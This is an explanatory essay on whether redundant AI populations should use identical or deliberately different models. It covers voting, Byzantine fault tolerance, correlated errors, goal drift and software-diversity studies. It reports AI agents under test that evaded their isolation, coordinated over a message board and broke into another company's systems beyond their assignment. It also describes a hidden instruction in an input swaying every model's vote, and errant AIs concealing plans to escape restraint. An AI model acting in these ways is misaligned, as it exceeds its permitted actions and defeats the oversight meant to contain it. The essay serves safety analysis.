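# Identical or Deliberately Different Copies in Redundant AI Populations

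## The choice between identical and different AI copies

Redundancy means giving one job to several components so that it still gets done correctly if one of them fails. AI developers can do this by running several AIs on the same task and comparing their answers. Software is easy to copy, so the simplest way to get another answer is to run the same model again. With more effort, an operator can use deliberately different models. Which choice is safer depends on what goes wrong and how long the arrangement has to last.

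Suppose a company lets AI manage its records, and the system may permanently delete an archive only if three of four AIs approve. Each AI reads the request, checks whether a contract or court order still protects the files, and votes yes or no. The company can use four copies of one model. If a corrupted file misleads one copy, the other three outvote it. But if the model itself misreads a certain date format, all four copies make the same mistake and approve the deletion. The company could instead buy models from four builders and hope that only one of them has trouble with dates. It would then have to test four systems, and they might also disagree about other things, such as how important it is to keep an old archive.

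The worry also comes up in proposals for real systems. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment process in which 21 AI agents each build a portfolio and another agent acts as chief investment officer. If they all run on one language model, their errors may coincide in ways that peer review among the agents does not fully detect, and 21 methods can turn into "a single hidden bet". The paper mainly recommends drawing the agents from several models and including conventional optimisers that use no language model.

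### Instances, designs and shared faults

An *instance* is one running AI, with its own inputs and memory. Its *design* is the trained model it runs. The architecture (the layout of the network), the data and the training together determine the design. All instances copied from the same design form a *lineage*. A *redundant population* is a set of instances that do or check the same task, so that some can fail without the whole population failing.

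A redundant AI population is *uniform* if it has one design, *mixed* if it has one main design plus a different checker, and *diverse* if it has several designs of equal standing. The Space Shuttle came close to the mixed arrangement. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) reports that the Shuttle flew with four redundant computers that could vote out any one that disagreed, and a fifth, independent computer as a backup.

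A *shared fault*, which engineers call a common-mode fault, makes several instances fail on the same input. The misread date is an example. *Design diversity* is the deliberate use of different architectures, data or training to reduce shared faults. *Error correlation* measures how much more often two systems fail on the same inputs than they would if their failures were independent. On the usual scale, 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the two systems always fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models in its forecasting experiments.

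Different models also fail together, though less than identical copies do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would produce, so the number of suppliers is a poor guide to independence. Fadel (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, points to evidence that AI agents conform to majorities, so a population that starts out fairly independent may become less so as its members interact.

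### Voting when a member may lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, apart from buying better parts, the only way they knew to make a computer reliable was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. If one of three processors is broken, the two working ones outvote it. This works as long as all the working processors produce the same output, which requires them to have the same input.

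A *Byzantine fault* is a failure in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including by giving different values to different peers. The name comes from a story in which several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, even though some of them may be traitors.

Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant tells the first that the order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he has to obey the commander every time. The second lieutenant reasons the same way, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. With a fourth general, each of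 the three lieutenants can pass on the order he received, compare three versions and follow the majority, so a single liar cannot make the loyal ones act differently. Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

Computer scientists now usually write f for the number of faulty members. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which presented a method that made such voting fast enough for ordinary networks, explains why the group needs at least 3f + 1 members. In a group of n, up to f members may never answer, so the group has to be able to decide on n − f replies. But the silent members may be sound but slow, in which case up to f of the replies that did arrive come from faulty members, leaving as few as n − 2f sound ones. The sound replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must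 be at least 3f + 1.

The group also needs a *quorum*, the number of agreeing votes required before a decision takes effect. For 3f + 1 members, the quorum is 2f + 1. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, because 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1. At most f of those can be faulty, so at least one sound member belongs to both groups. Because a sound member does not vote for contradictory decisions, two such decisions cannot both pass. deVadoss and Artzt apply this rule unchanged to AI, so an operator who wants to tolerate one faulty AI runs four and acts only when three agree. Tolerating two requires seven members and five votes.

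Lamport and colleagues showed that if generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the loyal ones can agree on an order however many traitors there are. Their method relies on a known time limit, after which a missing message counts as never sent. Castro and Liskov also sign messages but do not assume that limit, and their system still needs 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f faulty ones.

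AI doesn't fit the scheme perfectly. Castro and Liskov require every member to be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. Language models generally choose their words partly at random, so two instances that are working correctly may word the same judgement differently. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a small common set of options before the vote. For deleting the archive, the options could be yes and no.

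A more serious limit is that the rule depends only on how many members are faulty, not on why they fail. In the records example, the date fault makes f equal to four, so a guarantee that covers one faulty member no longer applies. Castro and Liskov state that they assume independent failures, and that to make this true under attack, an operator may have to run different implementations of the program and the operating system, with different passwords and administrators. For AI, deVadoss and Artzt warn that identical copies could all fail in the same way, and recommend different architectures and training data, ideally from a variety of vendors. Any estimate of how much reliability each extra voter adds also rests on the assumption that failures are independent.

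### Institutions that might last for millions of years

For a company's archive, people outside the voting group can notice a bad decision and replace the models. Nobody would be outside a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine, and it could contain many agents with goals of their own.

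Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable if its security technology could stop every internal challenge. This stability is attractive, but it is dangerous if the singleton is bad. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, its people may leave, or better ideas may arrive from abroad. A singleton has no neighbours, so it can't be corrected in these ways. Bostrom describes this as having all the eggs in one basket.

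If AI instances did a singleton's work, their redundant population would have to catch its own faults for a very long time, with no outsider to step in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how durable AI-run institutions could be, estimates that it is technically feasible for them to last at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Over such a period, a fault that occurs once in ten thousand years is almost certain to appear. Much of the essay's argument relies on redundancy. If a computer stores many copies of a piece of data, the chance that random local damage alters most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The essay notes that the errors must be independent, because no scheme for storing information inside a computer can protect it from a meteor that hits the whole machine.

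A goal is harder to preserve than a file, because an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns may change what it pursues. *Goal drift* is a change in what an instance pursues after its makers have trained and tested it. One of Forethought's remedies is again a vote, among many AI systems that have slightly different backgrounds and judge the matter independently. The vote would remove drift that is effectively random, but not drift in the same direction in most of the voters. Forethought also acknowledges that its arguments do not identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

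### Selection and master copies

Drift happens to an instance. A population can also change while no instance in it changes at all, simply because operators copy some kinds more than others. *Selection* is a change in a population because heritable differences affect how often its members get copied. It does not require biology. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes over three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin:

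- Variation: the members of the population differ in their traits.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
- Unequal copying, or differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Selection needs all three conditions. Software meets the second almost automatically, and the third holds wherever customers or managers prefer one model to another. Their reason may be a bad one, since Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can also help a product spread.

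Natural selection requires variation, and a uniform AI population seems to have much less of it than a living species. Evolution in viruses and bacteria depends on occasional errors in copying DNA or RNA. Forethought argues that digital error correction could reduce the rate of such errors to effectively zero. Some variation would remain, because instances work in different contexts and receive different inputs over time. This variation matters for selection only if the operator copies it into new instances. For example, new instances that inherit the memory of a successful old one would also inherit its acquired habits.

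A *master copy*, a protected stored version of a design, closes that route. Operators may make new instances only from the master copy, so new instances don't inherit what earlier ones picked up in service. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined a similar arrangement for software copies of human brains. The copies all start from one tested saved state with the same motives, and fresh copies replace them after a short period of work, before experience can change their values. Master copies do not by themselves stop selection between designs. An operator who keeps two of them and gradually runs more instances from one than from the other meets all three conditions for selection, and preventing this requires further rules about copying.

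### Differences in use, differences in design

Even "identical" copies, meaning instances of one design, can give different answers because they received different inputs, because they carry different memories, or because of *sampling*, the partly random choice of each next word. These differences arise in use, whereas differences in design lie in the data, the training run or the architecture and exist before an instance handles its first task. To tell the two kinds apart, a tester can reset both instances to their starting state, give them the same input and fix the random element. Any remaining difference comes from the design.

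By this test, telling one copy to play the sceptic is a difference in use, since the instruction is another input. Such differences may still help. For example, a copy that reads a clean file will not repeat a mistake that another copy made because its file was corrupted. But if the model learned something false in training, every copy starts with the same error, whatever its role.

Designs can differ slightly or greatly. The examples that deVadoss and Artzt give range from training the same network again on another subset of the data, or with a different random starting point, to using a neural network alongside a decision tree and a system of hand-written rules.

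### Errors and goals

An instance can cast a wrong vote because it misreads the date on the archive, or it can read the date correctly and approve the deletion anyway because it prefers the result. Forethought makes the same distinction, arguing that an AI that shares an institution's goal will sometimes act badly, but only by accident and never through actions optimised to destabilise the institution.

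An accidental wrong vote and a deliberate one look the same in the tally, and the 3f + 1 rule covers both, since arbitrary behaviour includes deliberate behaviour. They differ in how they are likely to combine. An instance with a goal of its own can wait for the vote that matters, whereas an accident can happen at any time. Several instances with the same goal can also act together without communicating. *Goal unity* is the degree to which instances would choose the same outcomes when free to choose. Fresh copies from one master copy have high goal unity, whether the goal is good or bad. Separately trained models may have less.

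Hendrycks argues that variation both decorrelates risks and speeds up adaptation. A farmer who sows several varieties of seed, for example, will not lose the whole field to a single disease. In a redundant population, these two effects conflict. Copies of one design share its faults, so a vote among them cannot correct a mistake they all make. Separately built designs share fewer faults, but their goals may also differ, and selection can act on their differences.

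## Which faults identical copies can correct

Suppose each copy of a model gets one yes-or-no decision in ten wrong, and the copies err independently. A panel of three votes wrongly if exactly two copies err or all three do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. A panel of five votes wrongly only if at least three copies err, which happens 0.86% of the time. Each further pair of copies cuts the failure rate to roughly a third.

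If a fault also hits every copy at once on 2% of decisions, the vote on those decisions is unanimous and wrong. The copies still err independently on the other 98%, so the total failure rate is 2% plus 98% of the previous rate.

| Copies voting | Independent errors only | With a 2% shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
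| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% |

Adding copies never brings the failure rate in the last column below 2%. An operator who already runs five copies would gain more by halving the rate of the shared fault, which lowers the failure rate to 1.8%, than by adding a thousand copies.

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model's errors are random or consistent. A model that slips at random on a tenth of its attempts scores 90%, and so does a model that always fails on the same tenth of the questions. Voting among identical copies nearly eliminates the first model's errors but corrects none of the second's.

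Voting can even make answers less accurate. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on some question, a panel of three is wrong about 65% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the general version for questions with many possible answers. As the number of samples from one model grows, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the vote's accuracy on the question approaches zero, even though the chance that at least one sample is right approaches 100%. Accuracy over a whole test converges on the share of questions where the model's most common answer is correct. In one of the paper's data sets, this limit was 45%, although the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the questions. On the other 25%, the right answer won with a minority of the votes because the wrong votes were split among several answers.

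### How much copies of one model differ

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, the tendency to pick one specific wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to answer inconsistently. Total error is the variance plus the square of the bias. The paper found that combining several outputs lowers variance's share of the error, as expected, since averaging does not remove a consistent mistake. It compares failures caused mostly by variance to industrial accidents, and those caused mostly by bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. If that comparison is right, voting among copies works best on failures that resemble accidents.

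The variance among samples can be large. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier result in which voting among samples from a single model raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. A gain that large is possible only if the samples mostly make different errors, and the paper describes those errors as closer to independent than to perfectly correlated.

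More recent evidence is less encouraging for models that reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' weights, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers drawn separately were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with free-form answers, reasoning cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident votes, but after statistical correction none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, data set and model beat a plain majority. A model may still be right more often when it reasons, but its remaining errors are harder to outvote, and agreement among its copies is weaker evidence that they are right.

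*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that N votes with an average error correlation of ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes can count as more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. At the 0.68 measured between forecasting agents on the same model, the limit is about 1.5. The paper, which deals with competition mathematics, concludes that telling each copy to use a different problem-solving strategy does not solve the problem.

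### Error correction over many steps

A very long-lived AI-run institution will carry out an enormous number of operations, and an error in one can spoil all the later ones. Forethought describes a standard remedy that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. The operator breaks the computation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware, and passes the most common output to the next part.

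This takes relatively little hardware because the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with repetition, as it does for stored data. If k repetitions leave an error chance of about e^(−ck) per operation, for some constant c, w operations produce about w × e^(−ck) errors. To keep that number steady as w grows, k only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of w. Going from a million operations to a trillion doubles the logarithm, so a computation a million times as long needs only about twice as much hardware for each operation. Storage needs even less redundancy, because good error-correcting codes can make the chance of losing a message as small as one likes while using only a small constant multiple of the original space.

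A similar scheme already works with language models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The system sampled the model repeatedly at each step and voted on the next move. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A few steps took notably more rounds, which the paper attributes to correlated errors, and the system needed a separate filter for suspect answers to reduce the effect of these errors. If the model had favoured the wrong move at any step, more voting would have confirmed that move.

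Forethought thinks it is fair to assume that small hardware errors are independent, as its condition requires, but not errors caused by earthquakes and fires, which hit many components together. To guard against those, it proposes that the institution keep copies of its data and its AIs in many distant places and replace each one when it is lost, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action can destroy them all.

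Goal drift can happen while every computer works correctly, so neither distance between the machines nor error correction stops it. If an operator runs an AI on five machines with the same inputs and random choices, and one copy changes its goals after reading a persuasive argument, the other four will change theirs in the same way.

### Votes among copies that see different things

To counter random drift, Forethought suggests having very similar systems carry out the same task and vote on the result. For each high-stakes decision, the institution would also start many fresh copies of the original AI and give each one a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies can then compare their views, and even advise on how to brief further copies. If their verdicts depend on which argument came first, a factor that should be irrelevant is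 affecting the result. Forethought expects this process to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all. If a dilemma keeps dividing the copies, a cautious institution could choose an option that is inferior but clearly not catastrophic, and keep its AIs away from that dilemma in future.

Some questions have too many possible answers for a vote to settle. Ten copies asked to design a power station would produce ten designs, and none would have a majority. Forethought suggests having one AI, or a few, propose plans, and requiring a majority of the others to approve a plan before it goes ahead. It compares this to the military rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. The voters need only believe that the plan is safe, not that it is the best available.

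Both procedures work only if at least some copies notice that something is wrong. If no copy can recognise a certain danger in a plan for a power station, the copies will approve the plan unanimously, whatever order they read the documents in.

### Sorting the faults

In the archive example, copies of one model can outvote a member whose memory chip flips a bit, one that has picked up an odd habit during months of service, or one that an attacker has taken over through a message that only it received.

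Voting among identical copies cannot correct the date fault, an unintended goal from training, or a misleading input that all the copies read. If an attacker hides an instruction in the archive request, and the model tends to obey such instructions, that one instruction can change all four votes.

The same attack may be harmless or fatal depending on how many copies it reaches. Drift may also be fatal if all four copies spend a year reading the same material. An operator can make some faults correctable without a second model, for example by resetting the copies at different times or by letting only one copy read untrusted text and pass just the facts to the others. These measures do not make flaws from training correctable.

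An operator can estimate what share of errors voting cannot correct by running the model many times on test questions with known answers. A vote can remove errors that appear in some runs but not others. In service, the answers aren't known in advance, so the operator cannot tell a correct unanimous vote from a wrong one.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference systems, the units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the one on standby. This backup relied on the same assumption as a vote between copies, that the units would not fail together.

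The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format. The number was above 32,767, the largest the format can hold. The standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same one data cycle later, within a fraction of a second, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. It treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

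The faulty software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the conversion had never overflowed. The calculation had no use after lift-off. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three within range.

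Confidence in the backup also made the fault worse. The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any software exception. This makes sense for a random hardware failure, because a healthy twin can take over. The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures", and noted that the rule had shut down two units that were still healthy. They could have kept sending their best estimates.

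Ten identical units would not have saved the rocket, but a ground test probably would have. The Board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. An AI developer can also test a model for shared faults before copying it, although a model that reads arbitrary documents receives far more varied inputs than a rocket on a planned trajectory.

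### Seven hundred agents and one main model

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave one another messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol. The episode is therefore close to a natural experiment on copies of one design, though the agents had separate tasks and were not voting on anything.

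About 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined, even though agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. If an operator had picked three of those 533 at random to vote on whether to go ahead, and each had voted the way it acted, the objectors would have won less than 2.8% of such votes, by the same calculation as at the start but with right and wrong swapped.

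*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* cites the incident as a sign that a population of near-identical agents "can fail as one". That warning seems fair, but the agents' common model was not the only thing pushing them in the same direction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists among the causes that agents adopted goals from one another and kept working at tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group that none of the company's models had solved. The 90% figure also leaves out most of the population, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only a small fraction found the board. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so having a second model from the same developer did not prevent the attack.

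Nobody has rerun the episode with a different mix of models, so we don't know how much of the agreement came from shared training. The episode does show that separation between copies needs protecting, because the agents were isolated to keep their errors independent and they got around that isolation themselves.

### Copies that restrain one another

Copies may have to stop a member that goes wrong by force, as well as outvote it. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, an undated blog post, models this for a group of superhuman AIs, each acting for a different person. Every AI has a capability drawn independently from the same distribution and some probability of turning against human interests. If one turns, the others can shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its capability. If they fail, catastrophe follows.

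The outcome depends heavily on how well the other AIs work together. If they can't cooperate at all, their combined strength is only that of the strongest among them, so they can never stop the most capable AI. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that this AI turns. Adding AIs tends to make the most capable one more capable, so it helps only if more capable AIs are less likely to turn, and it does harm if they are more likely to. If the other AIs cooperate perfectly, their strengths add up, and a larger group is almost always safer.

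Between these extremes, the post multiplies the summed strength of M cooperating AIs by M^(−c), where c measures the loss from collaboration. A c of 0 means perfect teamwork, and 1 or more means that teamwork never helps. The post then multiplies the result by a factor a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. It assumes an average 5% chance that an AI turns, lets c range from 0 to 1, and gives more weight to values of a that favour the escaper, since an AI can hide its intentions until a good moment.

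Early on, when the AIs' capabilities are still similar, the probability of catastrophe is at most 15% with ten AIs, with 95% confidence, and at most about 1% with 200. But the post also assumes that improvements compound, each one multiplying an AI's capability, so lucky AIs later pull away from the rest. An AI one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as capable as the median one in the early case and about 24 times as capable in the later case, where a probability of catastrophe above 10% remains quite likely even with 200 AIs. The post would therefore recommend redundancy while superhuman AI is new, but it expects the value of redundancy to fall later, perhaps quickly. These percentages depend on assumptions that the post presents as rough guesses, but it is clear why the value would fall, since having more AIs gives little protection against one that is far more capable than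 the rest.

Strictly identical copies avoid that problem. If the operator keeps restoring every instance from one master copy, none can pull ahead. The post's formula then simplifies, and the other n − 1 copies can stop one errant copy if a × (n − 1)^(1 − c) is greater than 1. Under the post's middle assumptions, c = 0.5 and a = 0.37, a group of nine is enough.

The formula also counts every other AI as an opponent of the errant one, an assumption that fits identical copies much less well. The post says the formula leaves out errant AIs that conceal their plans and cooperate. If one copy becomes errant because of something it encountered in service, the other eight may well oppose it. But if the cause is a goal that training gave to the whole lineage, the others share that goal, and the operator may be facing nine errant copies.

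## How far separate design prevents shared faults: the software evidence

If a different team had written the software for Ariane 5's standby unit, the standby might have coped with the number that shut down the active unit. This is the idea behind *N-version programming*, in which several teams independently write a program to the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the output that most of them agree on.

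Engineers have argued about N-version programming since the late 1970s. They used it mostly in safety-critical systems, because N programs cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have made extra programs cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again. The older studies are relevant to the choice between AI designs because researchers could compare many versions that different people had built for the same task.

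### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Early analyses of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. If so, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should both fail on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone.

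Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been through several million tests.

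Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

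About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. This fault made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Another mistake made programs fail together far more often. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed.

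Different faults can also cause joint failures. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes error masking, which could affect AI votes too. Suppose two models each report a nonexistent contract on 1% of archive files, independently of each other. If 90% of files have some genuine legal protection, "keep" is the right answer for them anyway, so the mistake changes the vote only on the other 10%. Each model then votes wrongly on 0.1% of files, and both do so on 0.001%, ten times the rate expected if their wrong votes were independent. The missile program combined many conditions in this way, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for masking.

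### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment had not tested the method as they practised it. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also thought the task was too small, the testing too light and the rules on communication too loose. In UCLA's own study, teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

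In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, in addition to the programmers' own testing, and the rules on communication matched UCLA's. They also noted that the six-language study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. That study's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

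By the time of this reply, a NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of the critics, had already analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that such programs fail independently. But the critics seem to have been right that a stricter process leaves fewer shared faults. Bishop reports that in a later experiment that followed the critics' rules, 11 of 12 programs had no known faults left after two rounds of acceptance tests.

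Knight and Leveson never said that separate design is useless, though many people took their 1986 result to mean that. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) used the same data to pair each Virginia program with each Irvine one, counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed. The average pair failed 30 times as often as independence predicts, but 64 times less often than the average single program. Pairs differed widely, and only 36 of the 162 ever failed together. An operator who buys two versions can't tell in advance whether they form one of those 36 pairs.

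### Why isolated teams fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that joint failures should exceed the independent rate even if the teams never influence one another. They considered all the programs that teams might write for a job and defined the *difficulty* of an input, θ, as the share of those programs that fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability p = E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.

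Now pick two programs independently. On an input of difficulty θ, both fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where the last step is just the definition of variance. Independence predicts p² alone. Since a variance cannot be negative, joint failures can never be rarer than p² in this model, and they are exactly that rare only if every input is equally difficult.

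Suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and no program ever fails on the rest. Then p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Under the model, the rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. When one program fails, the input must belong to the hard 1%, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing too, instead of its usual 0.1%.

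A vote among three such programs still helps. The majority is wrong on 2.8% of the hard inputs, so the vote fails on 0.028% of all inputs, compared with 0.1% for a single program. This failure rate is 3.6 times lower, but it would be more than 300 times lower if the programs failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case, in which programs fail on average 2 times in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. The vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but would need only five if the programs failed independently. On inputs where more than half of all possible programs fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to fail, just as taking more samples does with a model whose most common answer is wrong. In one of their examples, the best number of programs was seven.

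### Methods that find different inputs hard

The Eckhardt–Lee result assumes that all the teams work in the same way and so have trouble with the same inputs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in 1989. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the extended model. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, each input has two difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and

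P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, joint failures can be rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

Suppose method B has its own hard 1% of inputs, again with a difficulty of 0.1, and shares none of them with A. Each program still fails on one input in a thousand, but at least one of the two difficulties is zero on every input, so the programs never fail together. The covariance is minus one in a million, which exactly cancels the product p_A × p_B.

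Such complete separation is hard to achieve. The table shows the same example with different amounts of overlap between the two sets of hard inputs.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as many |
| One in ten | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times as many |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 1,000,000 | The same |
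| None | None | Fewer |

Even with a 10% overlap, joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts, but 90% less common than they would be if two teams used the same method. The second comparison matters more for most purposes, because the operator can choose between a second method and more of the first but can't obtain independence.

Failures in separately designed programs are sometimes negatively correlated. Bishop describes two reactor-protection programs with faults in similar functions. One program's errors always produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0, and the other's did the reverse, so they could never be wrong on the same input. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in advance for a real system.

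### Forced diversity and its limits

A manager can leave the differences between teams to chance or impose them, for example by requiring different algorithms, programming languages or testing methods. Imposing them is called *forced diversity*. Under the Littlewood–Miller model, it is the better choice when the methods are equally good. Suppose five programs are to be written using three such methods, and the system works as long as one program does. Splitting the programs 2-2-1 among the methods is then expected to be more reliable than splitting them 3-1-1.

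If the second method is worse, the gain from using two methods may disappear. In the running example, two programs from method A fail together on one input in 10,000. Suppose programs from method B fail most often on other inputs, but still fail on 20% of A's hard inputs. An A program and a B program then fail together on at least two inputs in 10,000, so the operator would do better with two A programs, despite their shared weaknesses.

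Popov and colleagues show that forcing diversity is a good hedge when a manager doesn't know which method is better, which is often the case. Suppose one method produces an unacceptable program 2% of the time and the other 20%. With one program from each, the chance that both are unacceptable is 0.4%. If two teams choose freely, with even odds, it is 1.2%. Free choice does better only if teams pick the better method more than 76% of the time. This argument holds even if requiring different methods doesn't make the faults any more different. But a manager who knows which method is better could use it twice and cut the chance to 0.04%.

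Hedging seems to explain one of the paper's own results. In a set of programs that people had written to solve a mathematical problem, 1.6% of pairs with one program in C and one in Pascal failed together on some test, compared with 2.3% of pairs whose languages nobody had controlled. Yet when both programs in a pair were faulty, 24% of the mixed pairs had entirely separate failures, compared with 40% of the other pairs. The mixed pairs failed together less often overall because the Pascal programs were faulty half as often.

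Bishop likewise found that the choice of language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared. In several early experiments he reviewed, the specification was the main source of shared faults. In one, specification errors made up 12 of 104 faults at first but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Teams that follow the same ambiguous instruction can misread it in the same way, whatever tools they use.

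Under majority voting, different programs can also do worse than identical ones. Suppose three rare kinds of input each make up 1% of the total. Program A fails on kinds 1 and 2, program B on kinds 2 and 3, and program C on kinds 1 and 3. Each program fails on 2% of inputs, but two of the three programs fail on each rare kind, so the vote fails on 3%. Three copies of A would have failed on only 2%. This can't happen in a system that fails only when all its programs fail, because such a system never fails more often than its best program.

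### Contact between teams

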